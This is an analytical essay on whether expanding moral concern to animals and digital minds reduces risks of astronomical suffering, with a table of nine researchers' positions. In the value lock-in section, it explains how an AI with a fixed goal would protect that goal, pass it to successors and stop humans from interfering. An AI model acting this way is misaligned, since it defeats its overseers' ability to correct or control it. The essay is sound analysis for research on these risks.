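# Expert Disagreement over Whether Moral Circle Expansion Reduces S-Risks

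## Moral circle expansion, s-risks and the four claims in dispute

Moral circle expansion (MCE) is an increase in the kinds of beings whose interests people consider for their own sake, or work meant to cause that increase. An s-risk (suffering risk) is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far more than has existed on Earth so far. Since the mid-2010s a small group of philosophers, social scientists and AI researchers has asked whether MCE is a good way to prevent s-risks. Many of them belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible.

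Anthis and Paez (2021) argued in *Moral circle expansion* that people who want to prevent s-risks should prioritize moral circle expansion (MCE), ideally extending moral concern to every sentient being (any being that can have good or bad experiences). DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* lists MCE as one approach but warns that it could backfire. A donor who reads both will have trouble telling how much they disagree, because "does MCE reduce s-risks?" combines several questions.

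### The moral circle and its expansion

The image of an expanding circle comes from the historian W. E. H. Lecky, who wrote in 1869 that people's "benevolent affections" at first include only the family, then a class, a nation, a coalition of nations and all humanity, and finally influence how people treat animals. The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer popularized the image in *The Expanding Circle* (1981), which quotes Lecky's sentence at the front. In a passage reproduced in *Peter Singer on the Expanding Circle* (2004), Singer says the circle should stop expanding only once it includes everyone whose welfare our actions can affect, which means all beings able to feel pleasure or pain.

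By Anthis and Paez's definition, a community's moral circle has expanded since some earlier time if, and only if, the community now gives more moral consideration to a number of entities to which it then gave less than full consideration. The definition deliberately leaves open which attribute qualifies an entity for inclusion, so a community that starts to care about rivers for their own sake has expanded its circle, as has one that starts to care about pigs. The change also does not have to be an improvement; someone can agree that an expansion happened and think it a mistake.

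It also covers only gross change. Anthis and Paez imagine a society that stops giving consideration to group A, with 1,000 members, and starts giving it to groups B and C, with 100 members each. The circle now includes one more group but 800 fewer individuals. This still counts as gross expansion, because 200 beings get consideration that they did not get before. So you can't infer much about whether suffering will fall from the fact that a moral circle has expanded.

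Inclusion in the moral circle is a matter of degree. Psychologists measure it with the Moral Expansiveness Scale, which maps a person's moral consideration across concentric circles centred on that person (Syropoulos, Law and Young 2024). People typically put friends and family near the middle and animals and members of outgroups towards the edge. *Beyond the Expanding Circle* separates the circle's width (who is in it) from its depth (how much weight their interests get). Singer's view can be pictured as a cylinder, since it gives comparable interests the same weight whoever has them, and the philosopher Shelly Kagan's hierarchical view as a cone, with weight falling off towards strangers and animals. Two societies could both include chickens, but one could give their interests so little weight that a small saving on food would outweigh a chicken's agony.

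Moral circles can also differ in shape. Convergence Analysis' *Moral circles* describes one person who cares about all animals alive now but few future beings, and another who cares about humans in every period but no animals. It makes little sense to ask whose circle is larger.

### S-risks and the ideas around them

*S-risk FAQ* (Baumann, 2017) defines s-risks as events that would bring about suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". According to DiGiovanni, the meat industry killed at least 10 billion land animals a year from 1970 on, and about 70 billion a year by 2020. But *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) does not count animal farming as an s-risk that has already happened, because an s-risk would have to exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude. In this literature, factory farming serves as a small-scale precedent for s-risks.

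S-risks also differ from the better-known risk of human extinction. A civilisation could thrive while its computers ran on subprocesses that suffer, which would be an s-risk. An empty universe would be an existential catastrophe, but it would contain no suffering.

Baumann sorts s-risks by how they would come about. Incidental s-risks are side effects of pursuing other goals. For example, an advanced AI might run enormous numbers of simulations to predict how people will behave, and the simulated people might suffer. In agential s-risks, someone causes the suffering on purpose, as a sadistic dictator might after securing lasting power and advanced technology. Natural s-risks would occur without any agent causing them, for example if wild animals lived on many planets and endured the same hunger, disease and predation as on Earth. If humans carried wildlife to other planets while making them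 habitable, the resulting suffering would be incidental. Baumann offers these scenarios as informed guesses and thinks that s-risks nobody has yet imagined might outweigh all of them together. He considers natural s-risks the least worrying, since astronomers have seen no sign that animal life is common elsewhere.

A wider moral circle might help most clearly with incidental s-risks, because the people or machines causing them are either indifferent to the victims or would prefer to spare them but are unwilling to make the necessary sacrifices. More concern for the victims would change both attitudes. Protecting a sadist's victims requires something else, so DiGiovanni expects MCE, where it works, to reduce incidental and natural s-risks but only some agential ones.

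Many of the scenarios involve digital minds, possible sentient beings that run on computers. Philosophers dispute whether a computer could feel anything. Several popular theories of consciousness allow it, and Baumann supports it with a thought experiment: if chips that did the same job replaced a living brain's neurons one at a time, there would be no obvious point at which the brain stopped being sentient. Digital minds are central to the debate because there could be so many of them. Anthis and Paez add that a given stock of energy could support far more simple minds than human-like ones. A moral circle that included every animal but excluded digital minds might therefore leave out most of the beings who will ever suffer.

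Value lock-in is a point after which the values that govern the future become very hard to change. DiGiovanni describes how AI could cause it. An AI with a fixed goal judges every plan by that goal, including plans to change it, so it will tend to protect the goal and make sure its successors share it. If one such system beat its rivals and could stop humans from interfering, its values might last for a very long time. Advocates who hasten a moral change by thirty years ordinarily bring forward something that would have happened anyway, but if lock-in is twenty years away, they could determine which values last.

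Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that prioritize reducing suffering over creating happiness or other goods. The strictest views hold that nothing can make up for certain kinds of intense suffering, while milder ones accept more suffering only in return for a much greater amount of good. People can fear s-risks without holding any of these views. But the views affect how to read the dispute, which is about whether MCE reduces s-risks and so concerns only suffering. Someone who gives happiness equal weight might welcome a wider moral circle because it would lead future people to create trillions of happy digital minds, along with some miserable ones. That person could think MCE very good overall and also agree that it increases suffering.

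Three organisations come up repeatedly in this debate. The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit think tank, studies strategies for expanding humanity's moral circle, above all to farmed animals. The Center on Long-Term Risk works mainly on AI, especially on technical ways to prevent destructive conflicts between powerful AI systems. Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, according to Sentientism's *S-Risks with Tobias Baumann*. The center develops the case for suffering-focused ethics and looks for political reforms that would make compromise easier.

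### Whose circle, which beings, attitudes or behaviour?

*The hidden complexity of "moral circles"*, a 2023 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is the fullest attempt to analyze the phrase "moral circle". Its author wants wider concern for animals and artificial minds but would prefer that people use the term less.

The effect of moral circle expansion depends on whose circle widens, because present attitudes help or harm future beings only through whoever will then have the power to act on them. In a democratic future run by humans, those decision-makers may be ordinary people, so the public's moral circle is the one to widen. In other futures, they may be a small elite or AI systems. AI developers get special attention because, if researchers learn to give AI systems the goals they intend, some developers may build in something close to their own values, which lock-in could then preserve.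 Even scrupulous developers would face choices they could not easily avoid, such as whether an AI meant to act on what people would want after long reflection should also count what animals want, or whether an AI assistant should refuse to harm a digital mind when its user asks it to. If researchers fail to control an AI's goals, its developers' kindness will not carry over directly into those goals, though it might still influence some design decisions. A campaign that moved national opinion by ten points might do a great deal in the democratic future and almost nothing in the others, while the reverse could easily be true of a campaign aimed at a few thousand engineers.

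Most campaigns focus on one group, such as hens, but the hoped-for effect on s-risks concerns a very different group, such as digital minds. Anthis and Paez suggest that concern for farmed animals may lead to concern for future beings who are unlike us. The *Hidden complexity* essay cautions that more consideration for one group might have little effect on how people regard another. Both could be true for different pairs of groups, since concern might spread easily from pigs to fish but never extend to software.

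Some expansions conflict with each other. A person who comes to value ecosystems for their own sake may want humans to leave nature alone, while a person who comes to value each wild animal may want humans to intervene against disease and starvation. Anthis and Paez, whose definition counts both people as having expanded their moral circles, concede that these aims may be incompatible in many cases.

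The remaining ambiguity is between attitudes (who people believe matters) and behaviour (whom they act for). *The hidden complexity of "moral circles"* illustrates it with two invented characters. John thinks animals do not matter, but he is vegan and urges others to be vegan too, because he believes that cruelty to animals encourages cruelty to humans. Mary thinks animals matter but does nothing about it. Mary's circle therefore includes animals only if circles are defined by attitudes, and John's only if they are defined by behaviour.

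Many people seem to be like Mary. Anthis and Paez cite a survey in which about 87% of US adults agreed that farmed animals can feel pain and discomfort roughly as humans can, yet the share calling themselves vegetarian has stayed at about 5–6% since 1999. Someone can believe that a pig feels pain without believing that its pain matters, so 87% is a generous estimate of how many people include pigs in their moral circle. Anthis and Paez conclude that in some societies the circle people report appears to be expanding, while the circle their choices imply has clearly narrowed, given the more than 100 billion animals on factory farms. The narrowing is open to dispute, because if farmed animals' interests carried no weight to begin with, factory farming increased the number of victims without shrinking the circle.

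Attitudes may still matter. Syropoulos and colleagues report that moral regard consistently correlates with helpful behaviour towards people across social boundaries. The *Hidden complexity* essay very tentatively treats present attitudes as the more important target. It argues that future decision-makers will know more and have more control over their surroundings than people do now, so their actions will depend mostly on their values, which today's attitudes will shape more than today's habits will. It also argues that changing attitudes carries the greater risk of backfiring.

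Another of its characters, Susan, sincerely thinks that animals' interests matter. She also believes that existing is always better than not existing, so she supports factory farming because farmed animals would not exist without it. This argument is known as the logic of the larder. By the usual measures, Susan's moral circle includes animals. An advocacy group could persuade a million indifferent people to share her views and report a large expansion of the moral circle, yet the number of caged animals might increase.

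*Why I'm skeptical of moral circle expansion as a cause area* makes a similar point with a harsher case, arguing that a sadist who wants to cause as much suffering as possible could count as having a large moral circle. Susan is the better example, because a careful definition can exclude the sadist but not her. The sadist attends to other beings' interests only to thwart them, and Anthis and Paez place malicious intent at the opposite end of the scale from altruism. Susan wants what is good for animals but has, in the essay author's view, a badly mistaken idea of what that is.

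### Four claims

Even if two people agree that they are talking about, say, the attitudes of AI developers towards digital minds, they could mean any of four things by saying that MCE is a good way to reduce s-risks.

1. The sign claim: MCE lowers expected suffering.
2. The robustness claim: the sign stays the same when the assumptions behind it change within reason.
3. The size claim: MCE lowers expected suffering by a large amount for the effort it takes.
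4. The priority claim: MCE lowers expected suffering by more than other work that the same money or time could support.

Expected suffering is the average suffering across possible futures, weighted by probability. If future *i* has probability *pᵢ* and MCE changes the suffering in it by *dᵢ*, the expected change is the sum of *pᵢ* × *dᵢ* over all futures. The sign claim is that this sum is negative.

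The sign claim can hold while the robustness claim fails, as an example with invented numbers shows. In this example, MCE removes 1 unit of suffering in most futures but backfires in the rest, adding 5 units. If the chance of backfire is 10%, the expected change is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 5 = −0.4, so MCE lowers expected suffering. At 20%, the expected change is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 5 = +0.2, so MCE raises it, and the sign changes at one in six. Nobody can tell a 10% chance from a 20% chance when predicting the values of a civilisation centuries from now, so a person who puts the figure at 10% should accept the sign claim but have little confidence that it would hold up under further analysis.

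The size of MCE's effect is a separate question. MCE might be very unlikely to do harm but achieve almost nothing, or it might have large effects whose direction is hard to predict. DiGiovanni describes MCE as one of the most tractable ways to reduce natural s-risks and, in the same sentence, as possibly not "robustly positive". These descriptions are consistent because tractability bears on the size of the effect, while the doubt is about robustness.

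Anthis and Paez defend the priority claim, which is the most demanding of the four because it also depends on how good the alternatives are. They call one alternative, technical research on AI, promising. They also report AI researcher Paul Christiano's 2013 objection that moral values change as people reflect on them, and that people who promote competing values may cancel out each other's efforts. If Christiano is right, MCE achieves less than it seems to and should rank lower, but it does not follow that MCE adds suffering. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering*, gives two general reasons for considering such risks together: effort spent on one risk is not available for another, which bears on priority, and measures against one risk may increase another, which can bear on the sign.

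Which claim a person needs depends on the decision. A foundation choosing where to send its next grant needs the priority claim. An animal advocate who would do the work anyway, for animals alive today, needs only some assurance about the sign, meaning that the work won't make the far future worse.

People can seem to disagree about whether moral circle expansion (MCE) reduces s-risks when they are actually addressing different claims. Suppose Ines works for an animal charity and Karl studies conflict between AI systems. Ines tells a donor that MCE reduces s-risks, because she thinks people who care about pigs will be somewhat readier to care about sentient software, which would lower expected suffering. Karl tells the same donor that MCE is not the way to reduce s-risks. He agrees with Ines about its effect, but thinks the same grant would do ten times as much good if it went towards keeping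 AI systems from fighting. Ines is asserting the sign claim, while Karl is denying the priority claim. Neither has given the donor any reason to fear that MCE does harm, though the donor may hear a contradiction and give even odds that it does. More evidence that concern for pigs spreads to software would not settle their disagreement unless it also showed how much a grant to each kind of work achieves.

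## Recording what each researcher has concluded

Between 2015 and about 2023, at least nine people took public positions on MCE as a way to improve the far future. Anthis and Paez did so in an academic journal. The others used blog posts, a forum comment, an introductory guide or an interview, and few of them separated the sign, robustness, size and priority claims. Most also expressed their confidence in words like "tentatively" and "mildly optimistic", which readers will interpret differently.

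### Verdicts that put MCE first

In *Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion Over Reducing Extinction Risk*, Anthis (2018) "tentatively" favoured MCE over AI alignment (work to make an advanced AI behave as its designers intend). He did so because he expected the far future to be much less good than most effective altruists assume and thought few people were working on MCE.

Anthis, who co-founded the Sentience Institute, based this verdict on several close judgements. He guessed that MCE would matter in somewhat more possible futures than alignment would, but that alignment was a little more tractable. MCE could make the difference between the worst futures and the best ones, while preventing extinction makes the difference between some future and none. He estimated that this gives MCE about twice the range of outcomes, but considered that advantage too small to matter much. Neglect favoured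 MCE more clearly, because he knew of many organisations in effective altruism explicitly committed to alignment and only one, his own, committed to MCE. He thought the strongest argument for alignment was that technical research tends to be easier than changing society.

He described his views as mostly intuitions. In a footnote he put the chance that the moral circle will fail to reach all sentient beings at "somewhere around 5-30%" and added that he was not prepared to justify the figure. On the simplest reading, this range limits how much MCE could achieve, because advocacy helps only in futures where the circle would otherwise have stayed too small. If a decade of work removed a tenth of that risk (a figure invented for illustration), it would change the outcome in 0.5% to 3% of futures.

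This verdict may not hold for a donor who cares mainly about s-risks. Anthis compared MCE with the most popular way to prevent human extinction. He deliberately left out AI research aimed at preventing astronomical suffering, which he called interesting but of uncertain tractability. He also judged the future by both its happiness and its suffering, and he says he weighs one against the other much as optimists about the future do.

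Anthis and Paez's 2021 case for prioritizing MCE is broader. They addressed it to everyone who wants to do the most good, or even just to avoid serious wrongs. Their main reason was that humanity's treatment of animals suggests a high risk of atrocities against future beings whom nobody cares about. They also expect that leaving out beings who matter will be a worse mistake than including beings who don't. This supports the robustness claim in one respect, since it gives even someone unsure which beings are sentient a reason to favor MCE, but it does not answer the worry that people who care about more kinds of beings will create more of them. Anthis and Paez do not argue that AI research aimed at s-risks would achieve less than MCE.

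### Verdicts that support MCE but rank it lower

Gregory Lewis donated $1,000 to the Sentience Institute on condition that Anthis publish the 2018 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, and he commented on a draft. In his public reply, Lewis disagreed with the post. He wrote that MCE should remain a "fairly junior member" of a portfolio of far-future work compared with AI safety, because few of the routes to an AI dystopia depend on how wide the AI designers' moral circles are.

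Lewis did not think MCE would do harm. He accepted that, other things being equal, an AI will be better if its designers do not discount the interests of other species. But an AI might learn better values than its designers hold, and designers who care about other species might still fail in many other ways. He also thought existing animal campaigns were poorly targeted for this purpose. He suggested that if the attitudes of AI developers are what matter, starting a petting zoo at the AI company DeepMind looks better than abolishing factory farming.

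In *Moral Circle Expansion Might Increase Future Suffering*, Vinding (2018) supported MCE but warned that it could add suffering unless people also prioritized reducing suffering. He called MCE "quite beneficial in expectation", but less beneficial and significantly less robust than promoting suffering-focused values, because people can care about a being and still accept its suffering for some greater good. He said the probability that a narrower moral circle would lead to less suffering seemed low "yet still significant".

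Vinding favours combining moral circle expansion with work to deepen concern for suffering. Deeper concern might never reach most sentient beings if the moral circle stays small, and people might leave the new members of a wider circle in agony if they think that suffering is acceptable. A funder who followed his advice would therefore fund both kinds of work.

Baumann has stated his view several times. In *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* (2017), he was "mildly optimistic" about spreading values, largely because a small minority who care about suffering might be able to prevent much of it with little effort. He compared this to factory farming, where society has adopted stunning before slaughter and basic welfare laws despite caring fairly little about animals.

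Baumann was "mildly optimistic" about moral advocacy as a whole, not MCE in particular. He used "moral advocacy" to cover MCE as well as the promotion of consequentialism (the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its outcomes), particular ethical views such as suffering-focused ethics, altruism in general and the case for reducing s-risks. He said that finding out which of these does most to reduce future suffering would need much more research. He suggested that advocates might do better with neglected ideas, such as concern for digital minds, than with more common ones, such as concern for animals. He was "fairly agnostic" about whether moral advocacy beats direct work on new technologies. He thought that the technological work could achieve more at its best, but that good opportunities were harder to find.

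Baumann published a post on longtermism and animal advocacy in November 2020 (longtermism is the view that the far future should weigh most in deciding what to do now). He then discussed MCE on its own in a podcast interview, Sentience Institute's *Tobias Baumann of the Center for Reducing Suffering on moral circle expansion* (2021). He called it a plausible priority because beings excluded from moral consideration usually fare badly. His other candidate priorities included shaping advanced AI directly, improving political systems and keeping malevolent people out of power. When the interviewer asked whether MCE might increase some risks, Baumann said he would take the concern "very seriously" but that it would be "too much" to conclude that nobody should do MCE at all.

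In his introductory guide for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which cites work from as late as 2023, DiGiovanni values MCE for its wide reach but warns that it could backfire in two ways. Future civilisations might create many more of the beings they have come to value, some of them with miserable lives. An AI trained to care about more kinds of beings might also make them suffer by mistake (a near miss).

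In his guide, DiGiovanni leans towards work other than MCE. He suggests that targeted approaches, such as designing AI systems that are less prone to destructive conflict, might be preferable because they avoid changing many things about the future at once. His summary of the broad approaches gives three examples: moral norms against risking large-scale suffering, political institutions that make compromise easier, and knowledge that future decision-makers could use. He discusses MCE in the body of the guide but not in this summary.

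DiGiovanni is just as critical of some alternatives to moral circle expansion (MCE). He thinks that alignment research is unlikely to be robustly positive for reducing s-risks, partly because an AI with ordinary human values might spread sentient life without doing much about the suffering in it. He also warns that promoting suffering-focused ethics could backfire if it inspires people to take drastic action based on mistaken beliefs about the world. A donor who drops MCE because it fails his test of robustness should therefore check whether the replacement passes.

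James Faville, who wrote the *Hidden complexity* essay in October 2023, reaches a conclusion close to DiGiovanni's. He would not abandon efforts to improve how future people treat animals and other neglected groups, but he would "strongly prefer" the versions that seem safest against known backfire risks.

### Verdicts that question the sign

Brian Tomasik, an essayist who advises both the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Center for Reducing Suffering, was early to raise the worry that moral circle expansion could backfire. DiGiovanni credits the worry to a 2015 piece by Tomasik and to Vinding's essay. Vinding quotes a passage in which Tomasik says that "more compassion by itself could increase suffering", because most people who care about wild animals want to preserve their habitats, and people who care about digital minds might want to create as many happy ones as possible.

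Tomasik concludes that advocates need to put special emphasis on reducing suffering, though he does not say that MCE will increase suffering on balance. In a guest post for Animal Charity Evaluators, he urged animal activists to consider how their work could make humane treatment of digital minds more likely. He also thinks well of spreading values in general. Anthis quotes him as arguing that most people already want to prevent extinction, so a person with unusual values probably has more leverage in spreading those values than in preventing extinction.

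Only one of the nine, a forum user called Question Mark, doubts outright that MCE lowers suffering. Question Mark leans towards negative utilitarianism (a suffering-focused form of utilitarianism) and published *Why I'm skeptical of moral circle expansion as a cause area* in July 2022. The post argues that MCE may not reduce suffering and might do active harm, mainly because people with large moral circles will probably want large populations. Question Mark expresses less confidence than most of MCE's supporters, and the post begins with a warning that its author is "very likely wrong about some or all of these points".

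### The positions on the four claims

In the table below, "doubts" means the author thinks the claim may well be false but does not reject it. A blank cell means the author takes no clear position. Baumann appears twice because his two statements differ in subject and emphasis.

| Author and date | Sign | Robustness | Size | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomasik (2015) | | Doubts | | No, emphasis on suffering comes first |
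| Baumann (2017), on moral advocacy | Yes | Leans yes | Leans yes | Undecided |
| Anthis (2018) | Yes | | Leans yes | Yes, over AI alignment |
| Lewis (2018) | Yes | | Doubts | No, AI safety comes first |
| Vinding (2018) | Yes | Doubts | | No, suffering-focused values come first |
| Anthis and Paez (2021) | Yes | Leans yes | Yes | Yes |
| Baumann (2021) | Yes | Doubts | | One of several candidates |
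| Question Mark (2022) | Doubts | Doubts | | No |
| DiGiovanni (about 2023) | Leans yes | Doubts | Leans yes, for natural s-risks | Leans no, targeted work comes first |
| Faville (2023) | Leans yes | Doubts | | |

Seven of the nine researchers accept or lean towards the claim that moral circle expansion (MCE) reduces s-risks on balance. One doubts it, and Tomasik thinks it depends on what else advocates promote. They disagree much more about whether MCE should be the top priority. Anthis and Paez put it first, five others put something else first or lean that way, Baumann is undecided and Faville doesn't say.

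Six of the nine researchers have doubts about MCE's robustness, including several who support MCE. They differ in how much robustness affects their choices. Anthis wrote in 2018 that every far-future strategy is so uncertain that differences in certainty between them matter relatively little. DiGiovanni, by contrast, uses robustness to decide which strategies to recommend.

The seven agree less about the direction of the effect than they appear to, because they are not all considering the same kind of work. Lewis was thinking of AI designers, Baumann in 2017 of a broad set of values, and Anthis and Paez of campaigns that start with groups such as farmed animals. DiGiovanni's "leans yes" is an interpretation, since he lists the benefits and dangers without saying which are larger.

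The researchers who agree on the sign also give no number that would show how secure that agreement is. In the earlier invented example, the sign changed once the chance of backfire passed one in six. Vinding's "low yet still significant" probability could be above or below that threshold.

The disagreement over priority is smaller than the table suggests. Anthis compared MCE with alignment, Vinding compared it with spreading suffering-focused values, and DiGiovanni compared it with targeted research. One person could accept all three comparisons by ranking research on AI conflict first, suffering-focused values second, MCE third and alignment fourth. Lewis and Anthis do conflict, because Lewis puts AI safety work above MCE. DiGiovanni also conflicts with Anthis and Paez if they mean that MCE should come before every other way to prevent s-risks.

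### Who has changed position

Anthis describes the clearest change of mind. Before he favoured MCE, he favoured alignment and other effective altruism work, especially movement building. He reconsidered after asking whether his view was biased, particularly by a low regard for other species and a wish to agree with his friends in the movement. He says he then re-examined the arguments and concluded that he had been "way off". His support for MCE also sounds firmer in the 2021 paper than in the 2018 post, although having a co-author and following the conventions of a journal article may partly explain this.

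Baumann's change was smaller. In 2017 he wrote that convincing more people of one's values "seems robustly positive", but added that he had unpublished reasons for thinking it less robust than it seems. By 2021 he was publicly discussing one specific danger, that someone in an escalating conflict might harm the beings others care about, out of spite or to carry out a threat. He still counted MCE among the plausible priorities.

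All these conclusions date from about 2023 or earlier. The Effective Altruism Forum has newer posts on the subject by other people, including *The Time of Moral Circle Calibration, Not Expansion* (October 2025) and *Animal Welfare is Just Part of AI Alignment Now* (March 2026). The table records what nine people thought on the dates shown, and some may think differently today.

### Surveys and other evidence of expert opinion

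Nine people who chose to write or speak about MCE are not a representative sample. In 2018 Anthis said he would like to see a survey of people with expertise in social, technological and philosophical research. He expected it would be hard to find enough respondents and even harder to correct for their biases.

The survey he had in mind would have covered the considerations behind his pessimism, not whether MCE reduces s-risks. These considerations include how likely the moral circle is to stop expanding before it includes all sentient beings, whether powerful future beings will use weaker ones for labour or entertainment, and whether efficient technology will make such use pointless. The answers would help to estimate how much suffering the future may hold if nobody intervenes, but would be of little help in judging whether an advocacy group can change that amount, or in which direction.

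The Sentience Institute had by then surveyed researchers in effective animal advocacy, as part of a project summarizing the evidence on the field's main strategic questions. These researchers had already chosen to work on helping animals, so even their unanimous support for MCE would be weak evidence that it beats AI research. They also know a lot about which campaigns change attitudes to hens, but that knowledge does not extend to how a civilisation with those attitudes would treat digital minds.

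Caviola and Saad's 2025 expert forecasts about digital minds bear on the size claim, because the earlier digital minds arrive and the more numerous they are, the more may depend on how people regard them. The forecasts cannot settle whether moral circle expansion reduces or increases s-risks, because two experts could both expect billions of digital minds by 2100 and still disagree about whether public sympathy would protect those minds or lead people to create more of them.

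Anthis also wanted someone to do the calculation explicitly, by assigning probabilities and values to the possible outcomes. He knew of one attempt, by Michael Dickens, who concluded that spreading values "may be better than existential risk reduction". In 2022, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours listed promoting positive values as a "potential highest priority area", meaning one that might rank among the top global problems after closer study. Both judgements cover far more than MCE, and neither is specifically about s-risks.

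A survey on this dispute would need to name the intervention and the alternative. For example, the first question could be how likely it is that spending an extra $1 million on promoting concern for digital minds among AI developers would increase expected future suffering. The second could be whether the same money would reduce suffering more if it went to research on preventing conflict between AI systems. Vinding, DiGiovanni and Anthis might well give similar answers to the first question, but to answer the second they would all have to rank the same two options.

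## Testing the case that wider moral concern prevents suffering

Seven of the nine researchers accept or lean towards the sign claim. The case for it depends on a causal chain that has four links when written out in full. Anthis and Paez divide the chain into two steps: people who care about a group help that group, and this progress makes later expansions of the moral circle easier. Baumann says more briefly that advocacy leads to better values, which reduce suffering.

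1. Advocacy changes values. A campaign persuades some people to care about a group they used to ignore, such as hens.
2. Concern spreads. Those people, or later generations, come to care about beings the campaign never mentioned, such as digital minds.
3. Values change decisions. People who care about digital minds write different laws, buy different products and design different machines.
4. Decisions spare victims. Fewer beings suffer as labourers, test subjects or entertainment.

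The first three links matter for every type of s-risk, but sparing the victims is easiest with incidental s-risks. For example, a firm that uses sentient software as labour might only have to pay for a gentler design. Preventing natural s-risks takes more effort, because people would have to act to stop suffering that nobody is causing. With agential s-risks, the chain works only if people other than the perpetrator care enough to intervene and have the power to do so.

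Anthis and Paez think the most dangerous scenarios may be agential ones, in which someone builds hardware designed to produce as much suffering as possible, for revenge, blackmail or sadism. If they are right, moral circle expansion offers the least protection against the most dangerous scenarios.

### Why powerful beings might exploit weaker ones

Wider moral concern can only prevent suffering that would otherwise happen. Anthis thinks powerful beings in the far future will probably use large numbers of weaker sentient beings. His main reason is that the strong have exploited the weak throughout human history, as predators did long before, and he sees little reason for this to stop. He suggests the weaker beings could be used, for example, to colonise distant parts of the galaxy or in scientific experiments, war games and safaris.

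Exploiters can use a being without hurting it, so Anthis also argues that its suffering could itself be useful to them. He thinks the history of evolution indicates that punishment may motivate workers better than reward. People might also want to watch good triumph over evil in a simulated world, and tell themselves that the simulated victims feel nothing. In a footnote, he says he is highly uncertain about the punishment argument, because the power of pain could be an accident of evolution that digital minds need not share. This matters because if pleasure could motivate sentient software equally well, even a slight concern for its welfare would be enough to make engineers use pleasure instead.

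An optimist could reply that technology will make exploitation pointless. Anthis does not expect the factory farming of biological animals to continue into the far future, because animals are an inefficient way to produce meat, but he worries about similar, more efficient systems. He also suspects, without citing a study, that people enjoy having power over sentient beings more than over a barren landscape. If so, they might keep sentient workers after they stopped needing them.

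Factory farming is the best evidence for his view. It shows that people can cause suffering on a huge scale when they profit from it and care little about the victims. Digital minds might do no better than chickens, even though their designers could choose what they feel. Farmers also had some control over what chickens are like, and according to Anthis and Paez, farmers used it to breed birds that grow so fast that some collapse under their own weight.

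Anthis puts the chance that the moral circle will not reach all sentient beings at 5–30%, a figure he calls "very intuitive". The estimate mainly reflects his worry about minds that are small or strange, such as a program that runs an asteroid mine and has nothing like a face. He expects the circle to keep growing, and thinks powerful beings will probably care a lot about any beings they see the way we see elephants.

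The chance of an s-risk from neglect could be much lower than the chance that the moral circle stays too small. Suppose there is a 15% chance that the circle stays too small, a 50% chance that powerful beings then use the excluded minds in astronomical numbers, and a 40% chance that this use involves intense suffering. These numbers are invented, but they imply an s-risk in 3% of futures. The risk could also be higher than that, because a society could include digital minds in its circle but give their interests almost no weight.

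### How far a little concern might go

Baumann argues that a society that cares only slightly about a group may still prevent much of the suffering it would otherwise cause, because efforts to reduce suffering have diminishing returns and the easiest ones come first. His example is farming, where he thinks simple welfare rules and the practice of stunning animals before killing them already avert much of the pain that animals would otherwise endure. He thinks the effect could be stronger in future if technology makes it easier to satisfy many values at once, as cultured meat might let people eat meat without harming animals.

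Baumann's examples support a weaker claim than the one he makes. Stunning spares an animal pain in its last moments but does nothing about the weeks or months before. Anthis and Paez describe billions of chickens living in dark, filthy and crowded sheds, and Baumann himself calls factory farming "still horrific". Anthis and Paez also report that people kill trillions of fish by decompression or by leaving them to suffocate in air, so most animals killed for food get no benefit from stunning.

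He adds the condition that the concern must be consistent and include all sentient beings. Most people care about dogs and cats, but this doesn't help pigs. A society that gave a little weight to every sentient being might therefore prevent more suffering than one that gave a lot of weight to only a few.

If a little concern is enough, many future societies will have enough of it without help from today's advocates, a consequence that Baumann does not draw. Advocacy would make the most difference in futures where people would otherwise hardly have cared about some group. That is a reason to work on behalf of the most neglected beings and to expect less from raising concern for animals that people already care about somewhat.

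### An argument that does not need a detailed forecast

Baumann argues that moral advocacy is "disjunctive", meaning that it can succeed in many different ways. People who design safeguards for advanced AI have to guess what AI systems will look like and which of them will matter, and their work may be wasted if they guess wrong. By contrast, advocates don't need to know which technology will be decisive, since the people they persuade can work that out later and act on it. Some of those people might help to shape AI, and their work could last even if society's values later drifted back.

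The argument shows that each of the four links in the chain could hold in many different circumstances, but its conclusion depends on all four. If each link had a 70% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all four would hold would be only 24%.

Baumann names three assumptions that his argument needs:

- Advocating a set of values increases the number of people who hold them.
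- Better values lead to better actions, at least on average.
- Human values have a real influence over the future.

Whether human values will influence the future depends largely on AI and on how long values last, which is a subject of its own.

Advocacy could fail to increase the number of supporters if it provoked enough opposition. Baumann is optimistic because people who disagree with animal advocates rarely campaign for the opposite view. He notes that there is no "anti-antispeciesism movement" (antispeciesism is opposition to giving beings less moral weight because of their species).

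But people can resist without forming a movement. *Longitudinal effects of human supremacy beliefs and vegetarianism threat on moral exclusion* (Leite, Dhont and Hodson, 2018) followed 219 people in the United States for 16 months. Those who saw vegetarianism as a threat were later more likely to exclude food animals, such as cows and pigs, from moral concern. They were also more likely to exclude chimps and dolphins, which the researchers had not expected. This is one way a backlash could work, but the study did not test whether advocacy campaigns make people feel threatened.

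### Do better values lead to better actions?

Baumann considers it "quite plausible" that better values lead to better actions, but he gives one possible counterexample: many animal rights advocates support preserving wilderness, where wild animals may suffer a great deal.

Psychologists have found that attitudes to animals predict some behaviour. Caviola, Everett and Faber (2018), in *The Moral Standing of Animals*, developed a six-item scale of speciesism, with items such as whether it is morally acceptable to keep animals in circuses for human entertainment. Scores predicted how people divided charitable donations, whether they gave time to help animals and which food they chose, even after the researchers accounted for related attitudes. In a separate sample of 242 Americans, the 14 vegetarians rejected speciesism much more strongly than the other participants.

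These choices required little sacrifice from the participants. When more is required, people's behaviour can differ widely from their attitudes, as with the many Americans who say that farmed animals feel pain as humans do but continue to eat meat. Marshall, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *When development constricts our moral circle*, attribute such gaps partly to social norms and practical constraints. A person may care about climate change, for example, but not install solar panels because they are expensive or because none of the neighbours has them. Similarly, people who sincerely cared about digital minds might keep using them if everyone else did and the alternatives were expensive.

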